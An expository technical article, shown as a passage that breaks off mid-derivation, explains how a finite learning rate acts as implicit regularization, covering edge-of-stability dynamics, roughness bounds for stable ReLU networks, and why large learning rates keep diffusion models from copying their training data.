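# Finite learning rate as implicit regularization in the training of generative models

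## Background: learning rates, diffusion models and the puzzle of memorization

The learning rate sets how far a model's parameters move in each step of training. It affects where training ends, though practitioners mostly treat it as a matter of speed, because training takes too long when the rate is very small and diverges when it is very large. A neural network usually has many parameter settings that fit the data about equally well, and a step size that never shrinks to zero rules some of them out. This is a form of implicit regularization. It has attracted particular interest in diffusion models, the family of generative models that includes the image generator Stable Diffusion, because a diffusion model that fit its training data perfectly would fail by producing only copies of its training examples.

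### Gradient descent and the shape of the loss

Training a network means lowering a loss $L(w)$, a number that measures how badly the network with parameters $w$ does on the training data. Gradient descent lowers it by repeated moves downhill. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, write the update as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t),$$

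where the gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through the whole training set, so practitioners estimate it at each step from a small random sample of examples, a mini-batch. The method then goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Hardly anyone trains a network on the full batch, as *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) concedes, but the full-batch method is the conceptual basis for SGD, and much of the theory begins with it.

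As the learning rate $\eta$ goes to zero and the number of steps grows in proportion to $1/\eta$, the path of gradient descent approaches a smooth curve called the gradient flow, the solution of $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$. Gradient flow is the usual mathematical approximation to gradient descent, but its equation contains no learning rate, so it cannot describe the effects of a finite one.

The effect of a finite learning rate $\eta$ depends on the curvature of the loss $L$. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ in the parameters, and its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. For a single parameter $x$ with loss $L(x) = \tfrac12 S x^2$, the sharpness is $S$, and one step of gradient descent takes $x$ to $(1-\eta S)x$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at $x = 1$, the first two steps in a flat valley with $S = 1$ land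 at 0.9 and 0.81, and later steps continue toward the minimum. In a sharp valley with $S = 30$, the first step lands at −2, on the opposite wall and higher up than before, and the next lands at 4. Both valleys have the same minimum loss, but at this learning rate gradient descent settles only in the flat one. It converges when the sharpness is below the stability limit $2/\eta$, so with $\eta = 0.01$ it would settle in either valley.

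Gradient flow also settles in either valley, however steep the walls. It therefore leaves out the effect of the learning rate on stability, which is a serious omission for neural networks. Cohen and colleagues describe how the sharpness typically rises during full-batch training until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, in a regime known as the edge of stability. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that this regime never occurs in the limit of a vanishing learning rate.

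### Implicit and explicit regularization

Regularization is anything that moves training towards simpler or smoother solutions when several fit the data. An explicit regularizer is a penalty or constraint added on purpose, while implicit regularization comes from the training procedure, with no corresponding term in the loss.

A small regression problem illustrates both implicit and explicit regularization. If the loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, every pair of numbers that sums to 2 fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (50, −48). The two components of the gradient are always equal, so gradient descent from (0, 0) stays on the line $w_1 = w_2$ and ends at (1, 1). This is the smallest solution, although the loss doesn't penalize size. Weight decay, probably the most common explicit regularizer, adds a penalty $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. The minimum is then at $w_1 = w_2 = 2/(2+\lambda)$,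 slightly below (1, 1) when $\lambda$ is small. In this example, the starting point determines which solution gradient descent reaches, and the learning rate has no influence because all the solutions are equally sharp. Neural networks have solutions of very different sharpness, so the learning rate can affect which one training reaches.

Explicit ways to regularize diffusion models include weight decay, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and deliberate corruption of the data. Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) list these in *Taking a Big Step* and observe that copying stays moderate in practice even without them. They infer that some implicit effect must be limiting it.

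### How a diffusion model works

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes these models as nothing more than image denoisers. The description is fair, though it takes a few steps to explain how a denoiser can generate images.

The first step is to spoil the data. Take a training point $X$, shrink it a little and add Gaussian noise:

$$Y = \mu X + \sigma \xi,$$

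where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is the noise level. In the version that Wu and colleagues analyse, a time $t$ controls both factors, with $\mu = e^{-t}$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}$. At $t = 0.01$ the point is still easy to recognise ($\mu \approx 0.99$, $\sigma \approx 0.14$). At $t = 3$ only about 5 per cent of its amplitude is left and the rest is noise.

Now consider all the noisy points at one noise level together. They have a probability density $p(y)$, and the score is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla \log p(y)$. At each location $y$ it is an arrow towards the region where noisy data are denser. A classical identity, Tweedie's formula, ties this arrow to denoising:

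$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Y = y] = \frac{y + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p(y)}{\mu}.$$

The left-hand side is the estimate of the clean point behind $y$ that minimizes the expected squared error. The score and the optimal denoiser can therefore each be computed from the other.

Nobody knows $p$, so a network cannot learn the score by direct comparison with the right answer. Denoising score matching gets around this. The training program added the noise itself, so it knows $\xi$, and it can ask the network to predict that instead. For training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the loss at one noise level is

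$$\mathcal{R}_n(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left(s(\mu x_i + \sigma \xi) + \frac{\xi}{\sigma}\right)^2\right].$$

Each square is zero when $s$ returns $-\xi/\sigma$, so the network $s$ is trained to output the added noise, rescaled and with its sign reversed. This target is very noisy, because many combinations of clean point and noise can give the same $y$. But a squared-error fit converges to the average of its targets, and when $X$ ranges over the true data distribution, the average of $-\xi/\sigma$ at a given $y$ is exactly the score. Training draws fresh noise at every step, so the network receives a different noisy version of a training point each time the point is used. In practice, one network handles all noise levels and takes the level as an extra input.

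Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler starts from pure noise, moves a short way along the learned score, adds a little fresh noise, lowers the noise level and repeats. In continuous time this is the equation

$$dX_t = \left(X_t + 2\nabla \log p_{T-t}(X_t)\right)dt + \sqrt{2}\, dB_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the source of the fresh noise, and $p_{T-t}$ is the density of noisy data at the matching moment of the forward process. With the true score at every noise level, and a start from $p_T$, the end point is a new draw from the true data distribution.

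### Why the exact solution copies

With finitely many training points, the loss $\mathcal{R}_n$ has a minimizer that anyone can write down. Adding noise to the training set turns it into $n$ Gaussian bumps, one around each $\mu x_i$, and the minimizer is the score of that sum of bumps. This is the empirical optimal score:

$$s^\star(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(y)\,(\mu x_i - y), \qquad w_i(y) = \frac{e^{-(y-\mu x_i)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-(y-\mu x_j)^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

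*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) interprets the formula as every training point pulling the noisy point towards itself, with a weight that depends on the distance between them. The weights add up to one, and the noise level determines how even they are.

An example with two training points, at −1 and 1, shows the consequence. We ignore the shrinking (set $\mu = 1$) and consider the noisy point $y = 0.2$, which is slightly nearer to the right-hand point. At $\sigma = 1$ the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60, and the best guess of the clean point is their weighted average, about 0.2, so the pulls towards the two points nearly cancel. At $\sigma = 0.2$ the right-hand weight exceeds 0.9999, the best guess is almost 1, and the net pull towards it has grown to about 20. As the noise falls, the slightly nearer point therefore gets almost all the weight. *Generalization, memorization,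 and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) likens the last stage of sampling with this score to nearest-neighbour retrieval from the training data. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, describe the same behaviour as a guessing game in which the denoiser has to infer which training image lies behind the noisy one. When the noise is low enough, the game is too easy, and the sampler always ends on one of the training images.

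The same conclusion follows without tracing any single path. The backward process reverses the forward process, so at each noise level its distribution matches that of the noisy data it was built from. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies this to the empirical score, which is built from the training points alone, so at noise level zero the sampler can only produce training points.

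In *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models*, Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues (2025) sampled with the exact formula in place of a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. The samples they displayed matched the closest training images. They also cite a theorem by Pidstrigach showing that, with perfect sampling, any score sufficiently close to the empirical one also recovers the training data. To avoid copying, a network therefore has to differ from the exact solution by a fair amount at the low noise levels where the choice between training points becomes final.

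### The puzzle

Neural networks that fit every training label exactly often predict new cases well, which theorists call benign overfitting. This overturned the older statistical view that a perfect fit to the training data is a bad sign. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, attribute benign overfitting to implicit biases of the learning algorithm, and note that this explanation does not carry over to generative models, where a perfect fit is harmful.

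Ordinary regression and denoising score matching differ in how much the loss constrains the solution. In regression, the loss depends only on the function's values at $n$ inputs. Infinitely many functions fit the same $n$ points, some smooth and some erratic, and implicit regularization can lead training to a smooth one. In denoising score matching, the Gaussian noise spreads each training point over the whole space, so the loss depends on the function's values everywhere. Farghly and colleagues prove that only one function minimizes this loss, and sampling with that function reproduces the training data. To prevent memorization in a diffusion model, implicit regularization therefore has to keep training away from the minimizer.

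Something usually keeps trained networks away from the copying solution. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained EDM, a widely used image diffusion model, on CIFAR-10 and checked 10,000 generated images for copies. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With all 50,000 training images, they found no copies at any stage of training. With 5,000 or 2,000 images, copies became noticeable, and with 1,000 images and ten times the usual training length, copies made up over 90 per cent of the output. A standard network can therefore get close to the copying solution when the data are few and training is long. Copying also depends on more than the size of the data set. When Gu and colleagues gave the model random labels for the full 50,000 images, more than 65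 per cent of its output turned into copies.

Larger models also copy training images, though rarely. Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 images for each, 175 million in all. They identified 94 training images among the results by a distance threshold, and 109 after inspection by eye. Duplicated images are far more likely to be reproduced, so these counts are a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. On CIFAR-10, they searched about a million samples from 16 models, each trained on half of the data, and recovered 1,280 distinct training images. Gu and colleagues found no copies, but they used a sample a hundred times smaller and a different test for copying, so both results can be right. The claim that practical models do not copy is best read to mean that they rarely do.

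### Novelty and fidelity

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, say generalization requires both novelty, meaning that the generated samples include no copies of training data, and fidelity, meaning that the generated distribution is close to the true one. The distinction matters for all evidence on this subject because a model can have either property without the other. For example, a model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty, and one that replays its training set has high fidelity.

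A training method can therefore reduce copying simply by making the model worse, and a memorization score alone would not reveal this. The usual quality measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), does not reveal copying. It compares summary statistics of generated and real images, so copies of real images score very well. Gu and colleagues report near-optimal values for models that memorize a large share of their data. Comparing generated images with held-out test images does not help either. Marion and Wu found almost no gap between the distances to the training and test sets, even as a model shifted from producing new images to producing copies, because the two sets are so close to each other.

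Fidelity may not be a single quantity either. Two diffusion models trained on separate halves of a large enough data set can turn the same starting noise into almost the same image, and researchers have taken this agreement as a sign that both have learned the true distribution. Maillard and Goldt show that, in linear models they can solve exactly, such agreement can arise before the models have recovered the main direction of variation in the data.

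### Candidate explanations

A model copies its training data if both the fit and the sampling are exact. Farghly and colleagues point out that the model would avoid copying if either were inexact, so a sampler that takes coarse steps could help prevent it. Most proposed explanations concern the fit, and they are compatible with one another. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) survey the field in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* and conclude that no single explanation yet predicts when a given model will memorize.

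One possible explanation for why diffusion models can avoid memorizing their training data is limited capacity, since a network too small for its training set cannot represent a function that pulls samples towards each training point separately. Another is architecture, since a network that computes each pixel from a small surrounding patch cannot identify whole training images and instead recombines pieces of them. A third is training time, because copying takes more steps to begin when the data set is larger, and large training runs stop well before then. The fourth is the learning rate. Wu and colleagues argue that at low noise the empirical optimal score is so irregular that a network close to it would sit in a very sharp valley of the loss, where SGD with a large enough step cannot settle.

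## Regression in one dimension: how a large learning rate forces smoother solutions

Showing that a large learning rate prevents copying requires connecting sharpness, a property of a network's parameters, to copying, a property of the function the network computes. Theorists have worked out this connection in most detail for a small network that fits a curve to points with one-dimensional inputs, where the reader can check every step of the argument by hand.

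### The stability limit

As in the example of the two valleys, each step of gradient descent on a quadratic with curvature $\lambda$ multiplies the error, the distance from the minimum, by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The error shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which gives the limit $2/\eta$ on the curvature. With $\eta = 0.1$ the limit is 20. A curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so the parameter overshoots the minimum at every step but lands half as far away each time. A curvature of 25 gives −1.5, and after ten steps the error is 58 times its starting size. At exactly 20 the factor is −1, and the parameter alternates between the same two points forever.

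With many parameters, the error along each eigenvector of the Hessian follows the same rule, with the corresponding eigenvalue as the curvature. At a given learning rate, the largest eigenvalue therefore determines whether gradient descent converges, because divergence along one direction makes the whole run diverge. For example, in a valley with curvatures 20 and 1, gradient descent converges along both directions at a learning rate of 0.09. At 0.11, it diverges along the steep direction while still converging along the flat one.

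The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, but close to a minimum $w^*$ a quadratic with the same Hessian $H$ approximates it well. On that approximation, gradient descent obeys

$$w_t - w^* = (I - \eta H)^t (w_0 - w^*).$$

A minimum is linearly stable if gradient descent on the quadratic approximation of the loss, started within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, ends up no farther than $\varepsilon$ from it. For full-batch training, this holds exactly when the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, show that the same condition is necessary for SGD, with distances averaged over the random choice of mini-batches. The average path of SGD near the minimum follows the full-batch equation, so if that path diverges, the average distance from the minimum also grows. The condition is not sufficient for SGD,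 because mini-batch noise can drive it away from a minimum where full-batch gradient descent would settle.

### The edge of stability

On a quadratic, gradient descent either converges or diverges. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* measured the sharpness of real networks during full-batch gradient descent. Its main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a very small learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training, which the paper calls progressive sharpening, but stayed below the limit of 600. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the oscillations grew as the quadratic approximation predicts. The loss spiked after about 215 steps.

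In the network, the swings subsided instead of continuing to grow as they would have on the quadratic. The loss began falling again, though with many short-term rises, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training. The researchers found the same pattern in eleven variants of fully connected and convolutional networks, in a Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained on text, and in small networks trained on one-dimensional regression.

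This contradicted much of what optimization theory assumed. Standard convergence proofs require the sharpness to stay below $2/\eta$, because only then is each step guaranteed to lower the loss. The usual advice was therefore to keep the learning rate below 2 divided by the current sharpness, and ideally at 1 divided by it. Training that followed this advice at every step went far worse than training with a constant rate that exceeded this limit. When gradient flow was computed numerically for VGG, a standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A learning rate that stayed within the limit throughout would have had to be below 0.0009 and would have needed at least 16,622 steps, while a rate of 0.16 needed 329.

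A further experiment showed that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness. The researchers trained at a rate of 2/200 for 6,000 steps and then cut it to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only near the new limit of 300. The researchers did not claim that lower sharpness helps a network generalize, which needs a separate argument about the function.

Damian and colleagues later explained why the swings do not grow without end. Let $x_t$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction and $y_t$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In the simplified form that Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, use, the two obey

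$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} - y_t = \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{\beta}{2} x_t^2\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and $\beta$ measures how strongly wide swings lower it. When the sharpness is above the limit, $y_t$ is positive and the swings widen. Once $x_t^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the sharpness starts to fall. When it drops below the limit, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. The term with $\beta$ comes from the third derivative of the loss, so a quadratic approximation cannot predict this recovery. Central flows average out the swings and describe the smooth path that remains.

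### The limit in mini-batch training

With mini-batches, the full-batch sharpness usually levels off below $2/\eta$, and sometimes it does not settle at all. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different curvature that does settle at $2/\eta$, which they call batch sharpness:

$$\mathrm{BS}(w) = \mathbb{E}_B\left[\frac{g_B^\top H_B\, g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\right].$$

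For a mini-batch $B$, $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on that batch. The fraction is the curvature of this loss along the direction the batch would move the parameters, and batch sharpness is the average of the fraction over batches. The full-batch sharpness is generally lower, so it stops rising before it reaches $2/\eta$.

Liao and colleagues derived the size of the gap by adding gradient noise to the two equations above. Noise widens the swings, and wider swings lower the sharpness, so the balance moves down to

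$$\frac{2}{\eta} - \frac{\eta\beta\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha},$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. Averaging over a larger batch reduces that variance, so the gap should shrink in inverse proportion to the batch size. They tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of about 208 with the full batch and 191 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network the figures were 202 and 131. The gap in the fully connected network shrank somewhat faster than the formula predicts. The experiments support the dependence on batch size better than the formula's absolute value, which is sensitive to how one measures $\alpha$.

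Momentum, which adds a fraction $m$ of the previous update to each new one, changes the limit again. Most practical training uses it in some form. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) found that batch sharpness levels off near $2(1-m)/\eta$ with small batches and near $2(1+m)/\eta$ with large ones. At the common setting $m = 0.9$, these levels differ by a factor of 19. The curvature limit therefore depends on the batch size and momentum as well as the learning rate.

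The stability limit also has no effect until training reaches it. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained one small network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers and learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to 1, for 200,000 steps each. The final sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate only in the highest range. At lower rates, the paths stayed close to gradient flow, and the runs of all ten optimizers fell on nearly the same curve after the learning rates were converted to a common scale. Some of those runs ended with lower sharpness than they started with, so progressive sharpening does not always happen. Part of the reason is that 200,000 tiny steps do not take training very far. In this range, changing the learning rate changes how far training gets, and stability has no effect.

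Training at the edge of stability affects learning differently across examples. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell cars from trucks and split the run into two copies when the sharpness reached the limit. One copy kept its learning rate, and the other continued at half the rate, which took it away from the edge for a while. They compared the copies at equal values of learning rate times number of steps. With a squared-error loss, the copy at the edge made faster progress on deliberately mislabeled images and artificial outliers, and slower progress on typical and borderline images. This result concerns the speed of learning over a limited stretch of training, so it does not conflict with limits on where training can end, but it is evidence against treating the edge as a general protection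 from noise.

### From sharp parameters to bent functions

The one-dimensional theory concerns a network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons, which computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^k v_i\,\phi(a_i x + b_i) + c.$$

The function $\phi$, called a ReLU, returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron therefore contributes a flat piece and a sloped piece, which meet at a knot at $x = -b_i/a_i$. The slope of $f$ changes there by $|a_i v_i|$ in magnitude. Since $f$ is straight between knots, its second derivative consists of spikes at the knots, and the integral of $|f''|$ is the sum of the magnitudes of these slope changes. This integral is 4 for a tent-shaped function that rises with slope 2 and falls with slope −2, but it can be in the hundreds for a jagged curve over the same interval.

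Mulayoff and colleagues proved that if such a network fits every training point exactly, at a linearly stable minimum where no knot coincides with a training point, then

$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \;\le\; \frac1\eta - \frac12.$$

The weight $g$ depends only on where the training inputs lie. We call the left-hand side the weighted roughness of $f$. Its upper limit is 99.5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 9.5 at 0.1 and 2 at 0.4. These limits don't depend on the number of neurons or on where training started. A larger learning rate therefore allows only functions with fewer or gentler bends.

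The proof starts from the Hessian. The training loss is half the mean squared error over $n$ points $(x_j, y_j)$, and its Hessian in the parameters is

$$H = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \nabla f(x_j)\nabla f(x_j)^\top + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)\nabla^2 f(x_j).$$

When the fit is exact, every error $f(x_j) - y_j$ is zero, so the second sum vanishes. The first sum measures how strongly the outputs at the training points respond to changes in the parameters. Its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient, $\frac1n\sum_j \nabla f(x_j)$, and we can compute that length one parameter at a time.

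The output bias $c$ contributes exactly 1, because raising it raises every output by the same amount. A neuron contributes two squares. One comes from its inner parameters $a_i$ and $b_i$ and is proportional to $v_i^2$. The other comes from its outer weight $v_i$ and, for a knot in a given place, is proportional to $a_i^2$. Since $p^2 + q^2 \ge 2pq$, the two together are at least $2|a_i v_i|$ times a factor that depends on the position of the knot among the data. But $|a_i v_i|$ is the size of the bend. Adding up the neurons gives

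$$\lambda_{\max}(H) \ge 1 + 2\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx,$$

and since stability requires $\lambda_{\max}(H) \le 2/\eta$, the limit on the weighted roughness follows.

Going from squares to a product also answers a common objection to sharpness as a measure of a function, which is that the same function can be made to look sharper without changing its predictions. For example, doubling $a_i$ and $b_i$ and halving $v_i$ changes the Hessian but not $f$. The product $|a_i v_i|$ is also unchanged, so the inequality holds even for the flattest parameters that compute $f$. If those are too sharp for the learning rate, gradient descent cannot settle on any parameters that compute $f$.

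### Why the edges of the data escape

The weight is $g(x) = \min\{g^-(x), g^+(x)\}$. For a randomly chosen training input $X$,

$$g^+(x) = P(X > x)^2\;\mathbb{E}[X - x \mid X > x]\;\sqrt{1 + \mathbb{E}[X \mid X > x]^2},$$

and $g^-$ is the mirror image for inputs to the left of $x$. A neuron that switches on near the right-hand end of the data affects only the few training points beyond its knot. It adds little to the Hessian, even if its bend is large.

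If many inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the weight is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at $x = 0.9$, so a bend there counts about 800 times less than the same bend at the centre. Close to either end, the weight falls with the cube of the distance to that end. Beyond the last training point the weight is zero, so stability does not restrict the function there.

Mulayoff and colleagues tested the theory by fitting a network with 80 neurons to ten random points. They trained it from the same starting point with 200 learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.5, and 183 of the runs gave usable exact fits. The final sharpness matched $2/\eta$. The fitted curves became smoother as the learning rate rose, mostly in the middle of the data. At a large learning rate, the curve was flat at the centre but still bent strongly outside the range of the training points, where the theory predicts no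 smoothing.

A second experiment began with a learning rate of 0.0001 and tripled it once the loss fell below 0.1. The loss jumped, and training moved to a different exact fit with a smoother curve. A run that kept the original rate stayed near the first minimum. Since the two runs were identical until the change, the learning rate must account for the difference.

### Noisy labels

The discussion so far assumes an exact fit, but in many problems the labels contain noise, so fitting them exactly is a bad outcome. Denoising score matching is an extreme case, since its targets are themselves noise. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether gradient descent can settle on a network that reproduces every noisy label $y_i = f_0(x_i) + \epsilon_i$, where $f_0$ is the true function and $\epsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise with standard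 deviation $\sigma$.

Their answer uses $n$ evenly spaced inputs and a true function of zero, so the labels are pure noise. Neighbouring inputs are of order $1/n$ apart, while their labels differ by about $\sigma$. A curve that fits every label therefore needs slopes of order $\sigma n$, and its slope must change by about that much at most of the $n$ points. This makes its weighted roughness of order $\sigma n^2$, and its sharpness is of the same order. Qiao and colleagues prove this for every function that passes through all the labels, with high probability over the noise.

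For a fixed learning rate, the limit $1/\eta - 1/2$ does not grow with $n$, so once there are enough data points, no stable network can fit all the labels, even if it has far more parameters than data. An exact fit would stay stable only if the learning rate shrank in proportion to $1/n^2$. This also explains an older observation that gradient descent takes much longer to fit noisy labels than clean ones.

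It remains to show what stable networks do instead. When the fit is not exact, the second sum in the Hessian no longer vanishes, and in principle it could cancel part of the first. Qiao and colleagues show that it cannot cancel much. If the inputs lie between $-x_{\max}$ and $x_{\max}$, with $x_{\max}$ at least 1, and $L$ is the training loss, then every stable solution satisfies

$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \;\le\; \frac1\eta - \frac12 + x_{\max}\sqrt{2L}.$$

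The extra term is zero for an exact fit and stays moderate as long as the training loss does. The number of neurons again does not appear.

Limiting roughness limits overfitting because it reduces the variety of functions that training can produce. Inside an interval where $g$ stays above some positive constant, stable solutions have a bounded total bend, and such functions are too few to match arbitrary noise at many points. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the gap between training error and expected error on new data inside the interval shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the interval can cover the middle two-thirds of their range.

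Under further conditions they bound the distance from the true function itself. With $n$ now counting the points inside the interval, the mean squared error there is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{4/5}\left(\frac{x_{\max}}{\eta} + \sigma x_{\max}^2\right)^{2/5},$$

again up to logarithmic factors. The rate $n^{-4/5}$ is the best that any method can achieve in the worst case for functions with a bounded total bend. Kernel methods, which include very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training, cannot do better than $n^{-3/4}$ in the worst case. With ten times as much data, the first rate cuts the error by a factor of about 6.3 and the second by about 5.6. A network trained at a large learning rate owes its advantage to moving its knots, which lets it bend where the data call for it and stay straight elsewhere.

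The learning rate enters the error bound as $1/\eta$, so a larger one improves the guarantee. The result assumes that the network fits the data inside the interval at least as well as the true function does. But if $\eta$ is so large that every stable function is smoother than the true one, the network cannot meet this condition and the guarantee no longer applies. The learning rate therefore acts like the smoothing parameter in classical curve fitting, which smooths too little when it is too small and too much when it is too large.

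### An experiment with thirty points

Qiao and colleagues illustrated this with 30 evenly spaced inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The true function was a tent of height 1 with slopes of 2 and −2, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. They trained a network with 100 neurons by full-batch gradient descent, without weight decay or early stopping.

The network learned a simple curve with few bends at a learning rate of 0.4, but it fit the noise at 0.01. The error against the true function was lowest at intermediate learning rates and high at both very small rates, where the network overfitted, and very large ones, where the curve was too simple.

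The formula for the weighted roughness shows why these two rates gave such different results. In this design, the true function (the tent) has a weighted roughness of about 0.27, while joining 30 noisy points with straight lines gives roughly 14, averaged over the noise. For exact fits, the limit is 2 at a learning rate of 0.4 and 99.5 at 0.01. The larger rate therefore allows the tent but rules out the line through all the points, while the smaller rate allows both. The learning rate would have to fall below about 0.07 to allow that line.

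At large learning rates, the solutions were simpler because most of the knots had moved outside the range of the data, and many of the remaining neurons had become copies of one another within it. The network still had 100 neurons, but only a few distinct ones shaped the curve between −0.5 and 0.5. This resembles the sparse solutions produced by penalizing the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many coefficients to zero. It is quite different from the effect of a penalty that shrinks all weights a little.

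### What the argument assumes and leaves open

The proofs need the loss to have a second derivative at the solution, and for ReLU networks this fails when a knot falls exactly on a training point. Qiao and colleagues checked their trained networks for learning rates down to 0.01 and found no such knots. Mulayoff and colleagues were less sure that knots avoid training points when the learning rate is very large, since very smooth exact fits tend to have their knots at training points. They proved a second version of their bound for that case, with an extra term that is small only if the network has few more neurons than its bends require.

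The argument also assumes that training ends at a sufficiently flat solution. This solution need not be a minimum, because the inequality for noisy labels holds at any point where the loss is twice differentiable and the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. If the sharpness stays slightly above $2/\eta$, a slightly looser inequality holds. The theory does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a low training loss, or establish how long that would take. Qiao and colleagues assume that it does reach one, as it did in the experiments.

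The restriction on roughness depends on the learning rate at the end of training. When the Carnegie Mellon researchers cut the rate during training, the sharpness rose to the new limit, so a schedule that lowers the rate towards zero gradually removes the restriction. A network trained this way may still learn a smooth function, but the stability bound at its final learning rate gives no reason to expect one.

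Stability also narrows the set of possible solutions but doesn't determine which one training reaches. Mulayoff and colleagues repeated their experiment with different sizes of initial weights. With large initial weights, every increase in the learning rate led to a flatter solution. With moderate ones, all learning rates below a threshold led to the same minimum, which was flat enough to be stable at those rates, and only rates above the threshold changed the solution. The strong guarantees apply only to one-dimensional inputs. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) extends the roughness bound to inputs of any dimension, but when inputs have many dimensions, a network can satisfy such a bound and still overfit.

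## The theorem that large learning rates keep a diffusion model from an exact fit

In one-dimensional regression, a stable network cannot pass through many noisy labels, because the curve would bend more than the learning rate allows. Wu and colleagues (Conference on Learning Theory, 2025) extended this argument to denoising score matching. The exact fit there is the empirical optimal score $s^\star$, and a sampler that follows it copies the training data. They proved that $s^\star$ bends very strongly at low noise, that any network with nearly the same loss must also bend strongly, and that SGD cannot settle on such a network unless the learning rate is tiny.

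### One noise level and a simplified network

The training points are numbers $x_1 < \dots < x_n$, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between neighbours. The network learns the score at a single noise level $\sigma$, whereas in practice one network covers all levels. It has $m$ neurons and computes

$$s_\theta(y) = \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\phi(a_i y + b_i),$$

where $\phi$ is the ReLU. Each inner weight $a_i$ is set to 1 or −1 at random and never changes. Training adjusts the biases $b_i$ and the outer weights $v_i$, which must stay between $-A$ and $A$.

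Fixing the inner weights avoids a technical problem with derivatives when an inner weight passes through zero. The network can still represent the same functions, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, which the outer weight can absorb.

The limit $A$ must be large enough for the network to approximate $s^\star$. Wu and colleagues show that the slope of $s^\star$ changes in total by at most $C_n/(2\sigma^6)$, where $C_n \ge 1$ depends on $\mu$ and the data, and they suggest $A = C_n/\sigma^6$ as a safe choice. They call the limit a mild requirement because $A$ can grow as fast as any power of $1/\sigma$. However, the choice of $A$ has a large effect on the strength of the theorem.

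Each training step draws a mini-batch of training points, adds fresh noise to them and moves the parameters by $m\eta$ times the gradient. The factor $m$ compensates for the $1/m$ in the network and makes the stability limit on the sharpness $2/(m\eta)$. Because the noise is fresh, SGD minimizes the loss $\mathcal{R}_n$, which averages over the full Gaussian noise distribution. If training reused a fixed set of noisy points, the problem would be ordinary regression.

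### The exact solution is jagged

The formula for $s^\star$ gives every training point a weight at each noisy point $y$. We can read these weights as the probabilities that $y$ came from each training point. If $W$ is a training point drawn with these probabilities, then

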